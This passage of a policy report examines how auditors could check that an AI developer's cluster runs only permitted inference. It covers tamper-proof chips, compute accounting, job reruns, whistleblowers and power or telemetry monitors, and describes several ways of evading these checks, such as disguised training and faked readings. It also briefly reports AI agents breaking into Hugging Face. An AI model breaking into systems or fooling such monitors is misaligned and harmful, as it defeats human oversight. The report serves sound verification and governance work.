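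The retrofit would still have drawbacks for customers. Operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines, an approach used by two of the systems cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which requires moving each conversation's stored context between them. After a retrofit, every rack would have to do both jobs, probably less efficiently, and models too large for one rack could not run at all. As with disconnecting North's network, some research could continue inside single racks, so the retrofit works best together with a list of approved models.

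### Hardware that checks the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose a device called a flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"). It seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. The second processor can enforce rules, such as refusing any job above a certain size without a valid licence, and could block the chip unless the owner installed the latest rules about every three months. It can also encrypt a model so that it runs only on specified devices with specified safeguards in place. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and its makers could also have it permanently disable the chip.

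On South, such a device could enforce the approved list and the volume limit without relying on the developer's own software. But nobody has built one to the necessary standard. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years for them to spread widely enough.

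The extra circuits would probably take up little space on the chip. In a related design, 10,000 small security blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100. No published study has measured how much a chip slows down when a second processor handles all of its traffic.

Whoever controls the licences could also disable other people's computers. In one proposed scheme, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

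Chips could also slow particular kinds of work instead of blocking them. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting the capacity of one shared memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth reduced the performance of prefill (processing the prompt) by up to 80% and hardly affected decode (generating the output). Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode performance by 80% and hardly affected prefill. Tiny circuits can therefore target one phase of a model's work. But training resembles prefill, so a chip that slowed training this way would probably also process customers' long prompts slowly.

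### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried a limit on use in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying many of the graphics cards it made for gamers. In February, it announced that its new RTX 3060 card would run games as usual but mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards, at about half the normal speed. The card's software would recognise the mining calculation and slow it down. Nvidia said a secure exchange between the software, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

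The limit on the first card held for about three weeks, until Nvidia lifted it by mistake. Nvidia put a revised limiter on other cards from May 2021. Miners regained part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022.

Nvidia's task was easier in one way because its limiter only had to recognise one fixed calculation, whereas training methods change constantly. A developer with South would also have far more money at stake than any miner. But auditors could visit South, whereas Nvidia had no way to inspect its cards after selling them. A limit that holds for a year would last as long as the pledge, though the precedent is much more discouraging for a ten-year agreement.

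### Chips that can only run models

An inference-only chip would be practically useless for training, so it would not need to recognise forbidden work. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" based on such chips in a working paper. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. The United States and China would agree to stop producing chips that can train frontier models, and manufacturers would switch to inference-only chips. Governments would register the existing chips and check that nobody used them for training. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers add that the old chips would be phased out as the new ones arrived. The pause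 might last ten years.

Holliday says that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, and could also be limited to approved models. In the most extreme version, the manufacturer would build the model's parameters into the circuits, so nobody could change them to train a new model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a chip of this type, mainly to save energy.

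Chips designed for inference already exist, but their makers wanted to run models cheaply, not to make training impossible. OpenAI developed one, called Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and OpenAI's head of hardware told Tom's Hardware (2026) that the chip was not optimised only for the company's own models. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows that a rule can make training harder without preventing it. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* complained that American export rules aimed at training had left China with a chip well suited to inference. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Developers can still train on it, but they need about seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

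A chip can also fix a model's architecture (the structure of its calculations) but let the owner load the parameters. *Exstill* (2026) describes such a design and notes that a chip built for a single model becomes obsolete as soon as the model changes. Loadable parameters avoid this, but the owner could then install a stronger model with the same architecture trained elsewhere, so a regulator would again need a list of approved models. If the parameters are built in, the regulator has no loaded models to check, but correcting a fault in the model requires replacing the chip.

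This is why single-model chips would suit a long pause better than the hypothetical 12-month pledge. According to the hardwired pause proposal, frequent new models make such chips unattractive today, but demand should grow once frontier training stops. A developer would be unlikely to replace 250,000 H100-equivalents for a pledge that lasts only a year, and could not get the new chips in time.

The authors are optimistic mainly because any violation worth worrying about would be large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as serving customers. How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two after ten years. A pause would slow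 research into efficiency. If the compute needed fell 1.7-fold a year instead, the same run would take about 500 chips after ten years, still few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The authors acknowledge that hiding violations could get easier as methods improve, and they make the length of the pause depend on this. They also want a thorough census of existing chips, and rules to stop the makers of approved models from exploiting a monopoly. Scientists could keep using training-capable chips in internationally supervised centres for declared, open research.

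### Inference as a source of training data

All of these methods still allow inference, which produces both synthetic data and the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The amounts needed for training can be small compared with what a large cluster produces. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per example, South would take about a minute to generate the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train smaller models, so a volume limit can't catch a leak of that size.

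The training can then happen elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used distilled American models to train Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The hypothetical developer would not have to train abroad, because its pledge leaves 200,000 H100-equivalents free for training on data from South.

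A served model can also do research itself. The Institute for Progress found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. South could run thousands of research agents through the ordinary coding product, although they would still need other machines for large experiments.

The AI Futures Project's bans on training on customers' data and on buying AI-generated data are meant to prevent such leaks. Auditors could check compliance with the first ban reasonably well by tracing where South's conversation records go and inspecting the data that enters training runs. Deleting the records after a short period would help, since a researcher could otherwise rewrite them until nobody recognised the source.

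A ban on buying AI-generated data is harder to enforce. Invoices record purchases but don't show whether a person or a model wrote the data, and many people who write training examples use AI to help. Model-written text is also common on the public internet. Auditors could catch a supplier that bought large amounts of South's output and sold data back to the developer, but they would probably miss a smaller supplier that worked through another company.

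Limits on internal use are easier to check if they cover all staff, because auditors then only have to find out who owns an account. If the limits covered only AI research, auditors would have to judge what each conversation was about. According to AI Frontiers, though, inspectors with access to work records and computer logs could probably verify even a ban on autonomous AI research. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the quickest checks to set up, but these checks depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large, organised diversion from South would therefore be risky for the developer, while a few engineers using spare capacity might go unnoticed.

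### Which uses of South the pledge allows

| Use of South | Pledge as written | With a precise product definition |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the chat and coding models on sale when the pledge began | Allowed | Allowed up to the volume limit |
| Serving a new model under an old product name | Unclear | Forbidden without approval |
| Fine-tuning for customers | Unclear | Allowed up to 1% of capacity |
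| Developer's engineers using the coding product | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Selling output to a company that supplies the developer with training data | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pretraining or experiments when demand is low | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing the served models for safety | Forbidden | Allowed for a small, recorded share |

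The unclear cases matter because the developer could defend each in good faith. Its engineers were using the coding product before the pledge, and customers would expect the latest model under a familiar name. If researchers could use South, a new model would also make it more valuable to them, since better agents would do more research on the same machines.

Suppose a fifth of South, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, ends up generating data for the research department. Research then has 250,000 H100-equivalents instead of 200,000, and the delay falls from 4.3 months to about 3.25, assuming compute spent generating data is as useful as other research compute. The pledge would still preserve most of the delay, which is a reason to accept a restriction that auditors can only partly check instead of idling South as well.

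For a 12-month pledge, the best available combination is probably a scheduler, a list of approved models, a ban on internal use and slow links between racks. The developer will also want to sell the capacity that is idle at night. Cheap overnight processing for outside customers fits the definition of an existing product, but a supplier of training data would buy it too, so auditors should look at the largest overnight customers first.

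## Auditing by records, access and staff

Most of the restrictions on South depend on software that the developer runs itself. If its scheduler gave a tenth of the cluster to researchers, nobody outside the company would see it. Auditors can look for this by checking the developer's records against the capacity of its machines, a sample of work that is run again, and what its staff say.

A monthly audit of South would have six steps:

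1. The developer declares which machines South contained and what work they did, including the model and software behind each job.
2. The auditor gets access to the scheduler, billing and repair records, and to the site.
3. The auditor adds up the declared work and compares it with what the machines could have done. This is compute accounting.
4. The auditor reruns a random sample of the declared jobs.
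5. The auditor interviews staff in private.
6. The auditor reports the results, along with anything the developer refused to show.

Some limits require less auditing. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the capacity a company owns requires no check of how it uses the machines. A minimum share for one use, such as 70% for external inference, requires proof that the declared inference took place, but the auditor can ignore the remaining capacity. South's restriction requires more auditing because it forbids everything except the named products, so the auditor has to account for nearly every hour of machine time.

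### One month at South

The natural unit for the accounts is the H100-hour, which is one H100-equivalent available for one hour. South has 250,000 H100-equivalents, so its capacity over a 30-day month (720 hours) is 180 million H100-hours.

The developer's bills and account records show how many tokens its customers used. Suppose they used 243 trillion in the month, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter and 10% utilisation, this took

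243 × 10^12 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.1) = 135 million H100-hours.

The rest of the month might look like this:

| Item | Million H100-hours | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| Capacity | 180.0 | Inventory |
| Customers' chat and coding | 135.0 | Bills, account records, token counts |
| Fine-tuning for customers | 1.8 | Bills, job logs |
| Safety tests of the served models | 0.9 | Test records |
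| Repairs and maintenance | 9.0 | Repair tickets, invoices for parts |
| Idle for lack of demand | 30.6 | Scheduler logs, power readings |
| Unexplained | 2.7 | None |

The unexplained remainder is 1.5% of capacity, or 3,750 H100-equivalents running all month. If the developer secretly used that much for research throughout the year, the pledge would delay it by about three days less than planned, which hardly matters. But at 40% utilisation, one month's remainder of 2.7 million H100-hours provides 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the training run of DeepSeek-V3 used. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the remainder would have to stay below about 0.4% of capacity. So the auditor can't say whether a remainder is small enough without knowing what the limit is supposed to prevent.

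Utilisation is the least reliable figure in the accounts. If South served its customers at 12% instead of 10%, their work took only 112.5 million hours, and the developer had another 22.5 million for other work. That is equivalent to running 31,250 H100-equivalents all month, enough to cut the pledge's delay from 4.3 months to 3.6. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering. They suggest assuming a highly efficient developer, so that nobody gains by understating efficiency. An honest but less efficient developer could not then explain all its hours, so they propose that the auditor help it improve, perhaps with compensation. An auditor with access to the site could also time the served model on a few of South's racks under ordinary customer load.

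A developer could also inflate the work it declares by listing the same job twice or submitting code full of calculations that the chips never carried out. Auditors can catch repeated jobs by searching for duplicates. Baker and colleagues consider padded code harder to catch, though an auditor can have a compiler or an AI model look for unused operations. To check for invented customers, auditors can use ordinary financial methods, tracing a sample of payments to the bank and contacting some of the buyers. Free accounts leave no payments to trace, so auditors should be somewhat suspicious of a sudden rise in free use.

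### Rerunning a sample of jobs

Accounting can reveal hours missing from the developer's records, but it can't show that the records are true. To check that, the auditor reruns randomly chosen jobs on the declared model, using the same prompts, and compares the answers. This would reveal made-up records, a new model behind an old product name, or a model smaller than the declared one. A model half the size needs about half the computing time, and customers might not notice the difference, so substituting one would be a good way to free machines without leaving a gap in the accounts.

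A match shows that the declared model produced the answer, but not that the customer was genuine. Checking customers is still necessary.

Even when the developer is honest, reruns don't always match exactly. Chat products choose among likely next words partly at random, so the developer has to record the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Rounding can also change the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may change. In some models, other requests processed at the same time also affect which parts of the model handle a prompt.

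Baker and colleagues think developers can remove all these causes fairly easily for inference by recording the seeds, rerunning whole batches of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic, where addition involves no rounding. A less demanding method tolerates small differences. The auditor feeds the recorded answer back through the model and checks that each word was among the model's likely choices at that point.

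Training jobs, such as fine-tuning for customers, need a different check. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and the auditor repeats the training between two neighbouring ones. Training records are easier to fake. A developer could splice together pieces of different runs, or write code that copies in the finished parameters instead of calculating them. Defences include using verifiably random numbers to set the order of the data, and testing whether each checkpoint best fits the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have done little testing of these defences, and a random data order does not work for reinforcement learning that generates its data during training.

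The number of jobs to rerun follows from a short formula. If a share f of the jobs is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of jobs are false, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of jobs makes practically no difference. If an average conversation takes 10,000 tokens, South handles about 24 billion conversations a month, and 300 checks are as informative as they would be for a million. Smaller frauds need more checks. If only 0.1% of jobs are false, 300 checks find one 26% of the time, although repeating the audit every month for a year raises the chance to 97%.

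The formula assumes that the auditor draws from the complete list, that the developer can't predict the draw, and that a check always detects a false job. If checks miss a fifth of false jobs, the 95% falls to 91%. The formula also counts jobs, not the compute they use, so one false entry among billions could hide a large training run. The auditor should therefore draw H100-hours at random and rerun whatever job was using them, so that f becomes the share of the cluster's time used by false jobs.

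If one honest job in a thousand fails to match, 300 checks a month will produce at least one false alarm in 26% of months. A single mismatch should therefore lead to questions and a larger sample, not an accusation.

### Protecting trade secrets and customers

To rerun a job, the auditor needs the model itself, which is among the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning jobs in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides secure. The auditor supplies and operates the chips, so the developer can't rig the test. The developer guards the exits and the data connections, so models and code can go in but only a short answer, such as pass or fail, can come out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a neutral version for rival states, combined with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.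 Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. An audit of one company's pledge could start with much less, perhaps a locked rack at South that the auditor controls.

The auditor can't rerun customers' prompts that nobody has kept, and some customers choose an option under which the developer stores nothing. The best compromise is probably for the developer to send the auditor a hash of each conversation, which reveals nothing about the text. The auditor then picks a few hundred hashes at random, and the developer keeps those conversations and deletes the rest within days. The auditor must choose after the model has answered, because otherwise the developer could treat the chosen requests differently.

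Large customers could instead keep their own logs and submit them on request, and small ones could be exempt. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so expense is not a good reason to refuse.

The published report can be brief. Competitors need to know the unexplained share, the number of failed reruns and any refusal of access, but not the size of the model or the names of customers. The parties should agree before the first audit on which figures will be published, so that the developer can't later declare an unfavorable one confidential.

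### What evaluators could see in 2026

Outside evaluators worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but none of their published assignments was an audit of compute use.

Anthropic gave the broader access. In October, it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are an improvement on those for METR's first Frontier Risk Report. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for that report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence it could publish.

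Anthropic still keeps customer data and model architecture off limits. An auditor of South would need some customer records to check whether the buyers are real, and some details of the architecture to work out how many operations each token takes. Compute records may be easier to get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access to its information instead of publication.

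METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works in practice, although it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than whether a given cluster ran only permitted work. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers who trust METR learn a good deal from that, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own cluster idle would probably want numbers.

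OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
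- Goodfire is analysing models during training to find faults.

The evaluators can see some source code, training data and monitoring systems, which would also be useful in a compute audit. The published list does not include scheduler or billing records. The evaluators also have little time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assignment, and Apollo has four months.

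OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the evaluators' team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

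Auditors can cover little in a short visit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company for an earlier review. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. No team could read all of South's 24 billion conversations a month, which is a good reason to rely on random samples.

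### Interviews and whistleblowers

A serious diversion from South would involve the researchers using the machines, the cluster's operators and at least a few managers. Large AI projects employ many people who might notice something. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An auditor can show employees the declarations about their own work and ask whether they are correct. Employees who have agreed to lie must keep their stories consistent with each other and with the logs.

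As a cheap supplement, Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. These methods become less reliable as AI agents do more of the research, because a developer then needs fewer human accomplices.

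Employees will speak only if it is safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make interviews much less useful.

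Under the terms of OpenAI's pilot, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR story as HeadTopics reprinted it. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours, but they leave an employee who wants to report a violation with no private way to reach Apollo.

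Baker and colleagues recommend sending all relevant employees to regular private meetings of equal length, in a building that the auditor secures, so that a whistleblower's meeting looks like everyone else's. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what employees may disclose, for example a description of the violation and where to find the evidence, but not model files or code. A written rule like this would have made the dispute at OpenAI easier to settle.

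Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. Scher notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. To discourage false accusations, the programme for AI could pay only when independent evidence confirms the report. Because the invented pledge has no penalties, its signatories would have to set up a fund for the rewards.

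### Choosing the auditor

| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Can demand records and punish lies | May lack expertise, or target a company for political reasons | Hired specialists, identical procedures for all companies |
| Independent evaluators | Understand how developers train and run models | Depend on companies for access and sometimes for money | Guaranteed access, pooled funding |
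| Rival firms | Can recognise implausible claims and want to catch cheating | Would learn secrets and gain from a false accusation | Let them question the auditor without seeing the records |
| Foreign inspectors | Can reassure another state | Could spy for it | Escorts and a trusted cluster |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors permanently on site at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to Scher. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison makes the current arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank does not choose its examiners.

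For rival states, the difficulty is finding an inspector both sides trust. Petrie and colleagues consider this so hard that they would use tamper-proof hardware instead. Until such hardware exists, each side will probably have to send its own inspectors and accept the other's.

Independence is the hardest condition for private evaluators to meet. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded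 assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which limit moves between evaluator and company.

These rules don't change who selects the auditor. For the invented pledge, the other signatories could appoint one and pay it from a common fund, with access guaranteed for all 12 months so that the developer couldn't end the audit after a bad finding. An auditor that depends on a developer can still criticize it, though. In May 2026, METR said publicly that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

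## Checking the machines by measurement

The records that South's auditor examines all come from the developer, and a rerun tests only jobs that the developer has declared. Physical measurements can also pick up undeclared work. Every calculation uses electricity, and chips working on the same job have to exchange data, so a power meter or a network tap registers the activity whether or not anybody logged it. An auditor could measure in four places:

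| Place | Idle cluster | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's power supply | Almost nothing if the chips are off, a standby load if they are on | High and irregular | High, with a swing about once a second |
| Current into one chip | Low | Irregular, and different for prefill and decode | A repeating cycle, with a brief dip at each update of the model |
| Traffic between racks | Almost none | Usually modest | Very large exchanges at every step |
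| Traffic in and out of the site | Almost none | Customers' questions and answers | Little, until somebody takes out the finished model |

Sensors show what kind of calculation the chips are doing, but not whether it is for a customer's request, a reinforcement-learning attempt or a research agent's work. So measurement can help enforce the ban on training at South, but enforcing the ban on internal use still depends on account records and interviews.

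### Power at the site

North is easy to check. If the developer powers it down, its computers' power draw should fall from about 400 megawatts to almost nothing. One unexplained megawatt would be enough to run about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or more than twice as many if the chips are the newest. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or a quarter of a percent of the computation lost by powering down North.

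The meter is less informative if the chips stay on without work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, at 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. An A100 at full load draws around 370 watts. If North's chips behaved similarly, their idle draw could vary by 9% of full power, or 36 megawatts across the site, enough to run tens of thousands of chips. The real uncertainty would be smaller, because the highest readings came just after heavy work and soon fell. Even so, it is a good reason to power North down instead of just pausing its job queue. Where measurement can't give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to switch the hardware off and check continuously that it stays off.

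South stays on, so an auditor might try comparing its electricity use with its declared work. This works poorly, because the energy cost of an operation varies so much. On the A100 it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the format of the numbers, and still twofold within one format. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the most undeclared computation that an energy total can't rule out, as a share of the chip's peak capacity. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, their measurements give

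β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

The expression 2.14h + 0.26 converts the uncertainty about energy into operations. It grows with h because more declared work increases the uncertainty. The remaining machine time is 1 − h, which is doubled to 2(1 − h) because undeclared work might use a number format that runs twice as fast. The worst case is β = 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. This is an upper bound, and the best disguised run in the tests reached 0.41.

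South uses only about 10% of its peak arithmetic for customers, which gives β = 0.47. That is more than South could do even if all of it were used for a well-tuned training run at 40% utilisation, so the energy total would rule out almost nothing. The bound is probably loose. It comes from a single chip, and nobody has yet worked out a version for many chips sharing a power supply.

An auditor could tighten the bound by rerunning the declared work and measuring the energy it uses, which lowers the worst case to 0.34 of South's peak. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the standby power, it falls to 0.059. But rerunning helps only if the auditor knows the clock speed of the developer's chips, and no sensor that an auditor could deploy today can measure it. Even 0.059 of South's peak is as much arithmetic as 37,000 H100-equivalents do at 40% utilisation, enough to cut the pledge's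 delay from 4.3 months to about 3.5. Compute accounting did better in the example month, leaving 1.5% unexplained.

### The rhythm of training

Second-to-second changes in power use are much more useful than the total for telling training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results roughly once a second, and their power use falls by about 30% during each exchange. Inference lacks this regular pattern because customers' requests arrive at random times.

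The beat in a training run's power use is not perfectly regular, because a hot chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. Their program cuts the power readings into 16-second pieces and calculates how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that drifts only slowly from one piece to the next. Training produces such a frequency, while inference produces scattered noise.

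In tests on simulated data centres, one large job took 90% of the peak AI load while several small training jobs ran in the background. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the windows that contained only declared work. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records consumption every few minutes would be useless for this, but suitable meters are not unusual.

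Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training, most of which made little difference. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with it took 93% more compute, so a developer using it would get only about half the benefit from the machines it diverts.

The program still detected training that made up only a fifth of the AI load. At South, that would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller shares remain untested, and the method can only detect training in which the chips are synchronized. It also responds to anything else with a similar rhythm, which can include large batches of offline inference and the circuits that manage a chip's power.

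Batteries can also hide the power swings of training from a meter on the grid side, which would show a flat line. Some operators may install them to protect the grid from those swings. The auditor can instead put the meter between the battery and the chips. Metering the battery itself would also work, since it has to discharge and charge as the chips' power draw rises and falls.

### Readings from single chips

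Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Collecting these readings, called telemetry, adds no overhead and reveals nothing about the content of a job. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training.

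The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training. It also worked well on types of GPU that were not in its training data. Against disguises that were not in that data, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the designer of the disguise had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier. An auditor should therefore keep the classifier secret and retrain it whenever a new disguise appears.

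The greater weakness is that the readings pass through software the developer controls. The developer could report invented numbers or replay old readings from when it was following the rules. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant path from the chip's counters, a digital signature on every reading, and a way to prove that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues note that such tamper-resistant paths don't exist yet.

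An outside meter can help catch false readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a smart plug's reading at the wall. The rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts during several of the disguised runs, and the chip's own counters did not record the difference.

An auditor can avoid relying on the developer's software by clamping a probe around the cable that powers the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes such an experiment on one Nvidia H200. The researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of the current, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. They sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but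 accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

The researchers also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. For three kinds of disguise, the classifier caught at least 99% of the traces without having been trained on that kind. It caught only 48–88% of the fourth until the researchers added a rule that detects the brief dip in current when a chip updates the model. Detection then rose to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases the researchers measured.

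All the inference in that experiment was prefill (reading prompts), which resembles training more closely than decode (writing answers) does. This made the test harder in one respect, but the result provides little evidence about decode, which South's chips would spend much of their time doing.

### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier that recognises training needs examples of training, and training disguised in a new way may not resemble them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a program that learned only from recordings of the declared work (prefill, decode and idleness) and flagged everything else.

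The data came from 23.4 hours of current readings on one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In the time-sharing test, which involved continuous monitoring for hidden training episodes of five seconds to four minutes, it detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

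However, nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time, including when the false alarm occurred. The monitor watched only about half an hour of live inference. It raised no alarm in that time, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

An alarm from this program means only that the work is undeclared. The program was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip was doing non-AI work, and when Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, it flagged every window of prefill. At South, a legitimate new feature could therefore set off alarms on thousands of chips until the auditor had recorded it, which would be inconvenient but obvious to everyone.

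A monitor can fail without any visible sign. If training runs while the auditor is recording the "permitted" work, the monitor may learn to accept it and then miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recording. They should also run a known training job from time to time to check that the alarm goes off. These checks need to include disguised training, because in some of Kimpson's tests the monitor still caught undisguised training after it had stopped catching a disguised run.

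### Traffic inside the cluster

Traffic between racks may be the clearest sign of large-scale training. Each training step of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example moves thousands of times as much data as South sends its customers in a second. An auditor could count the bytes on each link without reading any of them. The count would be harder to interpret if South ran prefill and decode on separate racks, because that also creates traffic between racks.

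Some small-scale evidence supports this. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once, partly because it had learned to recognise the exchanges between chips. However, they used at most eight GPUs in one machine and inferred the exchanges from the chips' own readings instead of tapping a network.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

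Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to monitor the cluster's connections to the outside world. The procedure would work like this:

1. Every data cable into or out of the cluster passes through a gateway.
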